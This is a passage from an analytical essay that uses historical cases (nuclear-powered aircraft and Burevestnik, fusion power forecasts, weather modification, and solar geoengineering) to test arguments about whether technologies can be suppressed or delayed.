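Technical failure reasonably explains why the aircraft project ended, since fifteen years of work had produced nothing that could fly. It does little to explain why Pluto ended just after its greatest success. Hecla and Kemp write that Congress abandoned Pluto "not for technical reasons" but because it saw no well-defined military purpose for nuclear propulsion.

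These weapons had lost their purpose because ballistic missiles could do the job. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, while Pluto would have needed more than two hours to cover 10,000 km. Kennedy's paragraph on the nuclear aircraft does not mention missiles, but the rest of his message refers to them often. He raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled production capacity for the land-based Minuteman missile. He cited the new missiles as a reason to cut back the B-70, a supersonic bomber, and retire Snark, an earlier cruise missile with a conventional engine. The same reasoning probably played a part in his decision about the nuclear bomber, which was further from completion than the B-70.

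In the same message, Kennedy asked for the means to keep one-eighth of the heavy bomber force airborne at any time. The Air Force could do this by flying ordinary aircraft in turns, which was cheaper than developing nuclear-powered ones. The generals had wanted some bombers in the air when an attack came, and that didn't require any one aircraft to stay up for days.

Cost mattered, but the country could afford the aircraft, and Kennedy was willing to spend heavily on weapons he thought would be useful. Cancelling the aircraft saved an extra $35 million in the coming year, in a message that added $650 million to defence spending overall. Kennedy even kept the B-70 as a research project, for $220 million that year.

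Several accounts put more weight on danger. *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes Pluto's end to unresolved environmental and safety concerns, including the risk of irradiating populated areas during tests. NPR also says safety concerns kept the nuclear bombers on the ground. Kennedy's message does not give safety as a reason. Danger probably mattered more as an engineering problem than as a moral one, because shielding the crew from radiation made the aircraft so heavy. For Pluto, the safety explanation fits quite well with the lack of a clear mission, since a hazardous test flight is hard to justify for a weapon without one. Popular histories add that officials feared provoking the Soviet Union into building its own version. That fear may have had some influence, but the same officials were adding hundreds of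 ballistic missiles.

The availability of ballistic missiles as a substitute is the best single explanation for why the projects were abandoned, since it applies to both projects and both superpowers. The nuclear aircraft had serious feasibility problems, but Pluto failed because nobody went on pursuing it. Rivalry did not keep either project going. The Soviet Union had ballistic missiles too, so neither side had much to fear from going without nuclear engines. The case is also a poor example of restraint, because by 1964 there was little reason left to want such weapons.

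### Burevestnik

Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018 that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Russia calls Burevestnik (storm petrel) and NATO calls Skyfall. The Russian news agency TASS dates the start of development to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President Bush announced in December 2001. The treaty had limited defences against ballistic missiles, and a cruise missile of unlimited range could fly around such defences. According to Euronews' *Rússia testa novo míssil nuclear. "Único no mundo", realça Putin* (2025), Putin recalled that highly qualified experts had told him the goal was worthy but out of reach in the near future.

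For some years they seemed to be right. By Western estimates, Russia had tested the missile a dozen or more times by 2019, and only two of the tests were even partly successful. In August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Russia never named the weapon, but American officials said it was Burevestnik. Hecla and Kemp conclude from the radioactive traces that a runaway chain reaction occurred while a crew was recovering a missile with its reactor aboard. Russia carried on with the programme, and Lewis (2021), in *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, reported satellite radar images showing preparations for another launch in the Arctic. In October 2023 Putin claimed a successful test.

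Russia's top general said that the missile flew 14,000 km in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Norway confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, and its officials said that the missile had flown significantly longer than before, but they gave no distance or duration. If the reactor propelled the missile, this was probably the first nuclear-powered flight by any aircraft.

Hecla and Kemp reconstructed the missile from Russian videos, using factory objects of known size, such as a fire extinguisher, for scale. They estimate that it is about 9.5 metres long, flies somewhat below the speed of sound and most likely has a direct-cycle turbojet with a reactor producing about 4.3 megawatts of heat. Russia's flight figures imply a speed of about 930 km/h, which agrees with the reconstruction but is only modest support for it, because the videos and the figures come from the same government.

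Their analysis also assumes that the missile gets most of its power from the reactor, but their numbers make jet fuel look like an unlikely alternative. Supplying 4.3 megawatts for 15 hours would take more than five tonnes of it, which would fill roughly the whole body of a missile that size. A conventional engine would be somewhat more efficient, but not by enough to leave room for a warhead. So if the flight lasted anything like as long as Russia claims, a reactor probably powered it.

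Such a flight leaves a radioactive trail, though the missile's nickname, "flying Chernobyl", is an exaggeration, as Lawyers, Guns & Money argues. Most of the radioactivity that Hecla and Kemp calculate comes from argon-41, which forms when neutrons strike the air and loses half its strength in under two hours. They left out material leaking from the fuel, though they think a leak is likely. A crash would be much worse than the exhaust, and they think testing may be the most serious problem with the weapon.

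The missile adds little as a weapon. CSIS notes that Russia can already do the same job with ballistic missiles, and that Putin said in 2001 that the end of the treaty did not threaten Russia's security. Hecla and Kemp see the missile as a hedge against better American defences in future and as a "prestige weapon" meant to frighten. Ballistic missiles are more than ten times as fast, and ordinary air defences could shoot the nuclear-powered missile down if they detected it.

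After the October flight, Putin ordered the armed forces to start preparing bases for the missile but admitted that much work remained. In August 2026, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* reported that both Russian aircraft that track such flights had arrived on Novaya Zemlya. Russia does not seem to have announced another flight since then.

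### Sixty years later

Someone who believes the genie argument can fairly say that the idea came back. The United States and the Soviet Union had both abandoned nuclear flight, but Russia tried again once it had a new motive. This is also fairly good support for the one-actor premise, because a single government was willing to accept the expense and the danger. An earlier CSIS article, *The Nuclear-powered Cruise Missile*, asks whether Russian officials would be equally willing to overlook the problem of controlling a general AI that offered a military advantage. One missile programme cannot answer that, but it is not encouraging that the tests continued after seven people died.

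The delay matters as much as the revival. The Lexington panel's forecast period ended in 1968, so the 2025 flight, if genuine, came 57 years late. The general idea didn't depend on a new discovery. American engineers had already designed a nuclear engine for Snark, meant to keep it flying for up to 200 hours just below the speed of sound, and Hecla and Kemp consider Burevestnik closer to that design than to Pluto. The United States and the Soviet Union were rich and feared each other, but they left the idea alone for decades because they had better options. A prediction in 1964 that no country would soon have such a missile would have been right for about half a century, which is longer than most governments plan for.

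The case poses little difficulty for Bostrom's completion conjecture, since ballistic missiles had already provided the ability to strike a distant enemy. It is a much bigger problem for the popular version of the argument, because eighty years after the American programme began, no country has built the crewed nuclear bomber that the programme set out to produce. B-2 crews instead fly missions of up to 40 hours by refuelling in the air.

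## Fusion power: physically possible, wanted and still not delivered

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, powers the stars, so it is physically possible. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the early 1950s, private investors now fund it too, and hardly anyone has tried to forbid it. Yet by the autumn of 2026 no fusion machine had produced more electricity than it used. Demand for electricity has persisted throughout, whereas nuclear aircraft lost their purpose when ballistic missiles arrived. Fusion therefore comes closer than most cases to showing how long difficulty alone can delay a technology.

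### What a power plant needs

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide at great speed, so the fuel must be extremely hot. In 1955 John Lawson, who worked on the secret British programme, calculated the conditions a useful reactor would have to meet. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, retrace his argument that below about 50 million degrees the fuel radiates heat faster than fusion can replace it, whatever its density.

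Fuel this hot is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, and it leaks heat in other ways too. The confinement time, τ, measures how long the plasma keeps its heat. Fusion heating grows with the square of the density, *n*, because denser fuel has more collisions. The stored heat grows with *n* times the temperature, and the leak per second is that heat divided by τ. Fusion can therefore keep the plasma hot only if *n* × τ exceeds a threshold, which depends on the temperature. Designers can use thin fuel that keeps its heat for a long time or dense fuel that keeps it for a short time, but neither works if the fuel is too cold.

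The plasma in a magnetic fusion machine is typically about 250,000 times thinner than air, and at 150 million degrees it would have to hold its heat for about two seconds to stay hot without outside heating. Laser machines instead crush a pellet of fuel so hard that it burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart.

Researchers measure a fusion experiment by its gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A gain of one is a scientific milestone but too low for a commercial plant, which has to power its own equipment and loses energy at every conversion. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power probably needs a gain of at least 20 if the plant confines the fuel with magnets, or 100 if it uses lasers.

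A rough calculation shows why the laser figure is so high. Suppose the laser turns 10% of its electricity into light, and the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity. A pulse of 2 megajoules (MJ) then uses 20 MJ of electricity. With a gain of 100, the pellet releases 200 MJ of heat, which makes 80 MJ of electricity and leaves 60 MJ to sell. To supply 300 megawatts, the plant would have to repeat this five times a second for years.

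Neutrons carry about four-fifths of the fusion energy, and they damage the reactor's walls. The plant must also catch them in lithium to make more tritium, which hardly exists in nature. The electricity also has to be cheap enough to sell. Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy’s Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) cites cost estimates of up to $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050. Models suggest about $7,000 might be low enough for fusion to match today's American nuclear fleet, but only in favourable markets. If rival sources keep growing quickly, the cost would have to fall below half that.

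Researchers could not properly study the problem at each of these steps until they had solved the one before it. They found out how badly a hot plasma leaks only by making one. They still cannot test a whole reactor wall under working conditions, because no machine produces enough fusion neutrons for long enough. In the 1950s, forecasters could name several of the obstacles but had little basis for saying how long any of them would take to solve.

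### Forecasts and results

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy by predicting that people would find a method for the controlled release of fusion energy within two decades. He argued that the hydrogen bomb had already released fusion energy and that no known science ruled out controlling it. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists thought the prediction highly optimistic, while he insisted it was conservative. According to Modern Power Systems, when a reporter at the next conference asked how long it would take now, he answered "twenty minus two". He had predicted only a method of control, but even that was too optimistic, because the first substantial release of controlled fusion power came in 1991. Early predictions about machine intelligence have a similar record.

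The British thought they had succeeded much sooner. Their ZETA machine started running in 1957 and held plasma for milliseconds, about a thousand times longer than earlier machines, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. That August it began to produce large numbers of neutrons, as a fusion reaction would. In January 1958 the laboratory's director told 400 reporters he was "90 percent sure" they came from fusion, and ITER's *Back to the future* quotes the boast that for Britain this was greater than Sputnik. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer was sceptical because other machines had given off similar neutrons when they were too cold for fusion, but British observers attributed his doubts to national pride. Later measurements showed that ZETA was also too cold for fusion.

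Progress picked up in the late 1960s, when Soviet physicists announced that a ring-shaped magnetic device, the tokamak, held heat far better than its rivals. By 1976 American officials were confident enough to publish a detailed programme. Unlike Bhabha, they made their dates depend on funding. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976) set out five levels of effort, called Logics.

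| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Might never happen | None given |
| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | Late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

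Logic II costs more than Logic IV because a slower programme has running costs for more years. The planners listed physics and engineering results, as well as money, as influences on the pace. They said that more optimistic or pessimistic assumptions about those results would move the dates substantially.

Congress endorsed the goal in a 1980 law that called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning committee, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the government never carried the law out. The United States built no major tokamak beyond the one already under construction. The best gain from any tokamak is still about two-thirds, which the European machine JET reached in England in 1997. JET later released more energy in total, but *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel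 and Hsu, 2025) lists gains of only 0.33 and 0.37 for those record shots, which were mainly meant as a rehearsal for a larger machine.

That machine is ITER, an international tokamak in southern France that is designed for a gain of ten and will not generate electricity. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and expected first plasma in 2016. In 2024 the project's managers announced that research would start in 2034 and that experiments with deuterium and tritium would follow in 2039, four years later than previously planned.

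Laser fusion was the first approach to pass a gain of one. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 MJ of laser light to its target and got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5 (Nuclear News, *Breakeven breakthrough at the National Ignition Facility*, 2022). But firing the lasers took about 300 MJ of electricity, according to AIP, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used. An official at the announcement said the laser was not designed to be efficient (Rev transcript, 2022). By April 2025 the facility had raised its gain to 4.13, still far below 100.

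Private companies now promise the earliest dates for fusion power. Helion, an American company backed by Sam Altman and others, plans to generate electricity directly from the plasma's push against a magnetic field instead of using steam. It once said that its Polaris prototype could produce more electricity than it consumes as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had reduced this goal to producing some electricity from fusion. Its first power plant, Orion, is supposed to begin "initial operations" in 2028 under a contract with Microsoft, but a Helion executive has ruled out full power that year.

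Two physicists have also published doubts about Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably could not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires nuclei to stay much hotter than electrons, and Karl Lackner found that they probably would not in a power plant. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and finish doing so before the nuclei cool. Investors have still put in more money, as Stiffler (2026) reported in September in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. In October the company won $175 million in federal funding for better electronics, though *Helion получила $175 млн на полупроводники* (2026) notes that these will come too late for Orion.

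Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a more conventional design, a compact tokamak called SPARC, near Boston. In the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), its marketing chief answered the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away by saying "It's actually two years away". He meant that SPARC would switch on in 2027, but it will not supply electricity. By July SPARC was about 80% complete, and the chief executive had no update on the finishing date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The chief executive expects commercial fusion on the grid in the 2030s.

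These dates help the companies raise money, which is a good reason to discount them. Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*, citing a Financial Times report, puts private investment in fusion at a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It also quotes ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, as saying that no fusion plant will connect to the grid within five to ten years.

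### Too hard or too little money

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on governments that never paid for the plan, and the budget figures support this view. Logic III called for about $750 million in 1990, in 1978 dollars. The programme got $318 million, which was worth about $160 million in 1978 dollars because prices had roughly doubled, or about a fifth of the planned amount. In the mid-1990s Congress cut the budget again and told officials to concentrate on the underlying science instead of a schedule. This was close to Logic I, under which the planners had warned that a reactor might never be built. It isn't fair to count the missed date of 1998 as a failed forecast, because the date depended on funding that the programme never received.

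Dean goes further, saying that by 2004 magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition, the point at which the plasma heats itself, if the government had built a machine proposed in the 1980s. He may be right, but he had a stake in the answer because he had led the planning and then run an organisation that promotes fusion.

Funding cuts can't explain the earlier mistakes, because Bhabha's forecast and the ZETA announcement came decades before the cuts, when physicists did not yet understand how plasmas behave. The National Ignition Facility is an even better test of whether money was the obstacle, because military programmes paid for much of the work on lasers. In 1979 GAO supported pursuing this kind of fusion mainly for weapons purposes until scientists had proved it feasible. The facility cost $3.5 billion. In 2004 Dean reported that it should ignite a pellet around 2010, but ignition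 came in 2022, thirteen years after the facility was completed (Physics Today, *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, 2022). The lasers worked, but the pellets did not behave as the computer models had predicted.

Laser fusion and tokamaks have different problems, so the laser's twelve-year delay is only weak evidence of how late a tokamak would have been. Still, it suggests that a fully funded Logic III plan would also have missed its 1998 target. More money would probably have produced a demonstration reactor sooner than the actual programme will, though perhaps not one that anybody wanted to copy. The two explanations, underfunding and technical difficulty, also overlap, because a harder problem costs more to solve.

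The shortage of money also shows that governments did not want fusion very badly. Adjusted for inflation, the faster Logic III plan would have cost roughly twice as much as the Manhattan Project, spread over twenty years. The United States could have afforded that, but the energy crisis was ending and the country could get electricity from coal, gas and ordinary nuclear reactors. Governments kept fusion research alive for seventy years but would not pay for the fast plan. Fusion has not arrived partly because it is very hard and partly because nobody needed it urgently, so it is not a pure example of difficulty stopping a technology.

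### Why the bomb came first

The hydrogen bomb faced neither of these problems to the same degree. The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, less than three years after President Truman ordered work on the weapon to go ahead. The explosion released about ten megatons. The fuel was liquid deuterium, some of which turned into tritium during the explosion and fused with other deuterium, the same reaction that most power-plant designers want to use.

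The device worked because X-rays from an atomic bomb crushed and heated the fuel, which burned before it could fly apart. Laser fusion copies this on a tiny scale, but with far less energy available. Even a small atomic bomb of one kiloton releases about two million times as much energy as the laser pulse in the 2022 experiment.

A bomb also avoids most of the later steps. It has to work only once and is meant to be destroyed in the explosion, so its designers did not need walls that would last. They did not have to recover the energy they put in or produce electricity for less than the price of coal. They didn't even need most of the energy to come from fusion, and about three-quarters of the 1952 yield came from splitting uranium in the casing. Bhabha was right that the bomb proved fusion could release enormous energy, but it solved so few of a power station's problems that it gave him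 little reason to expect one in twenty years.

Part of the difference was urgency. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Truman's government feared that the Soviet Union would get the hydrogen bomb first. No country was as afraid of being second to fusion electricity. If the bomb had needed seventy years of work, the fear of a Soviet lead might not have lasted long enough to keep the work funded.

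Destructive uses do not always come first. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled fission chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first atomic explosion. The reactor used natural uranium, so it did not depend on the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge. The destructive use is easier when a brief, wasteful release of energy is enough and the energy source is already available. A weapon that has to run steadily lacks that advantage. The nuclear-powered missile needed a reactor that could work for hours in flight, and Russia's claimed success with one came about seventy years after the first nuclear power stations.

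## Weather control and solar geoengineering

In 1955, two months before Homi Bhabha made his fusion forecast, the mathematician John von Neumann predicted that people would soon control the climate. Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb and early electronic computers, and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In the same essay, he argued unusually carefully that nobody can halt dangerous technology. Governments later tried to control the weather, mostly without success. Nobody has yet tried to cool the whole planet, although that looks easier.

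### Von Neumann's argument

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann (1955) began by arguing that since the eighteenth century, countries had absorbed each advance in energy and transport by operating over larger areas. By the 1950s, he argued, the effects of technology reached around the globe, and there was no room left to expand.

He gave several reasons why the obvious remedy, banning the most dangerous technologies, would fail. The sciences depend on one another so closely that a lasting ban on one part would eventually mean stopping all of them. Useful and harmful techniques are so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought even military secrecy works for only about five years. A country that breaks a ban may gain a military advantage, so the ban would have to be enforced worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that would already have settled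 the conflicts that made the ban necessary. He gave most weight to a cultural reason, industrial civilisation's belief in invention. He expected people to accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

He did not think the situation was hopeless, and recommended day-to-day patience and good judgement. But he was sure about climate control and similar powers: "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited." Like "can" in the shortest version of the genie argument, "actual" is ambiguous. It could mean that somebody knows how to make a technology, or that somebody has it ready to use.

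Fortune magazine asked its contributors to imagine the America of 1980, according to The Free Press. Von Neumann gave some of his forecasts a looser deadline of "a few decades", which passed long ago.

| Forecast in 1955 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electronic machines will control industrial processes and help with logistics and planning | Correct |
| Nuclear reactors will compete with coal and oil | Partly correct: they supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity |
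| Energy may be free in a few decades, with coal and oil used mainly to make chemicals | Wrong |
| Scientists will soon be able to predict the effects of changing the climate on purpose | Far too optimistic |
| People will probably intervene in the climate in a few decades, on a vast scale | Wrong, unless accidental warming counts |

Von Neumann's best forecast was about automation, where he could point to machines with 10,000 vacuum tubes that already ran for days with few errors. He did worse when he reasoned from what physics allowed. He knew that a modest amount of material could have a large effect on climate, since he estimated that the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit if it had stayed up for fifteen years. He also saw that predicting the results in detail would be the hard part, but he thought science was close to managing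 it. A few years later the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a detailed weather forecast is useless after about two weeks. Long-run averages are easier to predict, but regional effects are still uncertain.

### Hurricanes and rain

Von Neumann had been promoting the idea for ten years. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes* describes a meeting he called in Princeton at the end of 1945, where leading scientists agreed that people might be able to change the weather deliberately. They thought this could matter in the next war, for example by causing a drought that ruined Soviet harvests. Soon afterwards the chemist Irving Langmuir and his colleagues at General Electric found a promising method, cloud seeding. Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below freezing. Dry ice or silver iodide makes them freeze,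 and the ice may then grow until it falls as snow or rain.

FOX6's *Change the weather?* dates the first seeding of a hurricane to 1947, during Project Cirrus, which Langmuir's group ran with the armed forces. The storm then turned and struck Georgia, and the public blamed the experimenters. Langmuir also believed the seeding had turned the storm, but it had probably begun to turn already.

The government tried again from 1962 to 1983 with Project Stormfury, this time with a theory of how seeding could weaken a storm. A hurricane's strongest winds are in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around its calm centre. According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, seeding was meant to strengthen the clouds just outside the eyewall until they formed a wider ring that replaced it. The winds would then slow, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms. Damage increases so steeply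 with wind speed that slowing the winds by only 10% would have been worthwhile.

According to the hurricane researcher Chris Landsea, scientists seeded Hurricanes Esther, Beulah, Debbie and Ginger on a total of eight days between 1961 and 1971. On four of those days, the winds fell by 10% to 30%. NOAA says the researchers attributed the other four days' failures to badly executed seeding or poorly chosen storms. That might have been true, but it meant that failures hardly counted against the theory that seeding weakens hurricanes.

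Observations of unseeded hurricanes eventually undermined the case for seeding. NOAA's *Hurricane Modification?* notes that a second eyewall often forms and weakens the first without seeding, so the seeded storms might have weakened anyway. Hurricanes also turned out to contain too little supercooled water for seeding with silver iodide to work. Suitable storms were rare, and the National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* says that proving the idea would have taken several hundred experiments. In a 1985 review quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury*, government scientists recalled that controlling hurricanes had "seemed to be physically attainable in the beginning".

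Rainmaking over land had similar trouble. The US government was spending more than $20 million a year on weather modification in the early 1970s, but the American Institute of Physics says the trials never produced truly convincing results. The public had also turned against the idea. Residents of South Dakota sued after a disastrous flood followed a government rainmaking operation there in 1972. Someone also shot at a cloud-seeding aircraft. Congress and the agencies cut the budget sharply between 1972 and 1975. China and some other countries still seed clouds.

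Soviet engineers proposed bigger projects, including a dam across the Bering Strait meant to melt the Arctic ice and warm Siberia. John F. Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, thought the dam was worth exploring with the Soviets. Mikhail Budyko, the leading Soviet climate scientist, advised against such projects because nobody could predict their effects. The dam was never built.

### Rain as a weapon

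The United States used cloud seeding in war before anyone had shown that it worked reliably. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to try to bog down North Vietnamese supplies in mud. Military analysts estimated that the seeding had increased rainfall by up to 30% in limited areas, but they could not know how much rain would have fallen without it. The American Institute of Physics says the effort "wound down in failure".

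The public learned its full extent in 1974, and the outcry led to the Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD. The UN General Assembly approved the text in December 1976, and governments began signing it in May 1977. Members promise not to make hostile use of environmental changes that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on one another. The treaty explicitly allows them to modify the environment for peaceful purposes, and it does not forbid research. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia each have a veto.

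These governments gave up very little that they knew to be useful. Rainmaking had disappointed them in peacetime and in war, and the Americans had cut its budget before the treaty existed. The best argument for calling ENMOD an act of restraint is that neither superpower could be sure the technology would always be so weak. The Pentagon had funded a secret climate modelling programme, Nile Blue, partly because it feared Soviet climate engineering. The Soviet government had funded Budyko to study how it might cool a region by spreading sulphates. Each side gave up a weapon that might have worked one day, but this was easy to promise while neither had one.

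The ENMOD treaty is weak evidence against von Neumann's claim that nobody can suppress a technology. It banned the hostile use of environmental modification techniques but not the techniques themselves. Its negotiators did not try to separate harmful research from useful research, which von Neumann had said was impossible.

### Shading the planet

Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space to offset global warming. *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* (Horton, 2024) describes the leading proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, in which high-flying aircraft would release a gas such as sulphur dioxide that would turn into fine reflective droplets. Near the ground, rain washes sulphur out of the air within days or weeks. It typically stays in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing it.

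Unlike hurricane seeding, solar geoengineering relies on an effect that volcanoes have already demonstrated. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 22 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the atmosphere and cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C for nearly two years, according to BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* (2026). Budyko had calculated in 1974 that a few flights a day, burning sulphur in the stratosphere, could counter serious warming. In November 2005 another Russian climate scientist, Yuri Izrael, wrote to Vladimir Putin urging him to start burning sulphur at once, as the historian James Fleming recounts in an essay reprinted by the Christian Observer (2019), but Putin did not take the advice.

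Solar geoengineering looks cheap compared with the damage it might prevent. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year directly and bring worldwide benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Even the lowest benefit would be a hundred times the highest direct cost. Heninger adds perhaps $100 billion a year in indirect costs, such as weaker solar power and slower crop growth, but the benefits would still be much larger.

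Calling solar geoengineering "feasible" needs some qualification, because nobody has a fleet that could carry the material high enough. Scientists also disagree by a factor of two about some basic aerosol physics, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* lists three phases of research before monitored cooling could begin. Done in sequence, they would take 10 to 22 years and cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion in total. The largest countries could easily afford that, and a desperate government could start without finishing the research.

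### Why nobody has done it

Countries usually do too little about climate change because each hopes to benefit from the efforts of others. Economists who study solar geoengineering expected almost the opposite problem. The Belfer Center at Harvard explains that one country's benefit could exceed the whole cost, so a "free driver" might put too much material into the stratosphere too early. This argument applies the one-actor premise to the climate, but no free driver has appeared.

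AI Impacts classes this as a resisted technological temptation, its term for a case where somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Heninger rejects the popular explanation that governments hold back for fear that geoengineering would become an excuse to burn more fossil fuel, because their climate policies show little careful planning. Heninger also rejects a second popular explanation, the lack of international rules, because that often does not stop large countries from pursuing their interests.

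His own explanation is a lack of research. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so funding bodies rarely funded research on it. Environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, campaigned against particular experiments. Without experiments nobody could measure the risks, and large countries would not act without knowing them. Scientists hardly discussed the idea in print until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article calling for research, over the passionate objections of some senior colleagues. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than fifty by 2009.

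This explains the lack of university experiments quite well, but explains less about governments. The Pentagon seeded clouds over Vietnam without waiting for a scientific consensus, and a military laboratory could have done much of the research on aerosols if a president had wanted it. The trillions of dollars in the headline also overstate the temptation. Heninger estimates that one large country would gain around $10 billion a year, at most about 1% of the global benefit. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which also draws on his studies of nuclear power and vaccine trials, gives uncertainty about who could capture the value as the main reason for doubting that these cases show strong resistance to temptation.

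Governments have also had little to lose by waiting. Most of the estimated benefit lies decades ahead, and the particles would start cooling the planet within months or a few years of release, so a government can leave the decision to its successors. Acting could hurt the country that did it. Early computer studies suggested that sulphate injection might shut down the Asian monsoons, and if the flights stopped after many years, temperatures would jump. A government that deliberately changed the climate would also get the blame for later floods or droughts, as the rainmakers did in South Dakota. Fear of harming one's own country or taking the blame is a good reason to abstain, but a self-interested one.

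### Balloons, companies and bans

Harvard's SCoPEx experiment shows how little it took to stop outdoor research. Its scientists wanted to release at most about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

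Some groups went ahead despite the opposition. bGlobal's *Блокиране на слънцето* counts two outdoor experiments with small amounts of aerosol since 2008, in Russia and Britain. Make Sunsets, a two-person American company, has launched balloons full of sulphur dioxide, according to Naked Capitalism's *Amid Efforts to Cool the Planet, Solar Geoengineering Draws Heated Debate*. Stardust Solutions, which is much better funded, raised $60 million in October 2025 on top of an earlier $15 million. It is developing a sulphate-free particle and says its role is to provide governments with tools.

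Research is also getting public money. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. WAMC's *Young scientists and geoengineering* (2026) calls this the first significant investment by a state funding body. The Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, by a former supporter of research, reports that the Environmental Defense Fund now runs a research programme and that another large environmental group supports such work. If Heninger is right that opposition to research was the main barrier, that barrier is getting weaker.

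Legislators, by contrast, have moved to ban these technologies. Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to alter the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Mexico said in 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering after Make Sunsets launched balloons there. None of these measures binds the governments most able to cool the planet. Green's *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* reports that Switzerland campaigned unsuccessfully for the United Nations to study and regulate solar geoengineering, and that no national government body has advocated using it.

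Rivalry could change that. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly treat these technologies as a source of strategic advantage, while the rules have not kept up. Such rivalry helped produce the atomic bomb, but it has been largely missing from geoengineering so far.

### Who could do it alone

The balloons show that some people are already willing to try solar geoengineering, but willingness alone is not enough. MIT Technology Review's *This alarmingly simple hack could let anyone tinker with the climate* (2019) discusses a campaign for ordinary people to launch balloons, each carrying a few kilograms of sulphur dioxide. One simulation that BGR describes used up to 11 million tons a year. At five kilograms per balloon, that would take about two billion balloons a year. Even at $25 each, the lowest price in the article, the balloons alone would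 cost around $50 billion, several times what Heninger expects a fleet of aircraft to cost.

Estimates of how many countries are able to carry out solar geoengineering depend on what "able" means. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *Geoengineering*, says dozens could do it, since about 35 have military budgets of at least $5 billion. Horton and two colleagues reach a much smaller number in *New paper* (2025), from Harvard's Salata Institute. They consider cooling the world by 1°C by the middle of the century, which would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Ten countries could manage that technically, but only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition from other countries. The institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) similarly reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

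The difference matters a great deal for the one-actor premise. If each able country had an independent 1% chance of deploying each year, a deployment within fifty years would be almost certain with ten such countries but only 63% likely with two. The chances are not independent, however, because the United States and China share scientific uncertainty and would face similar blame.

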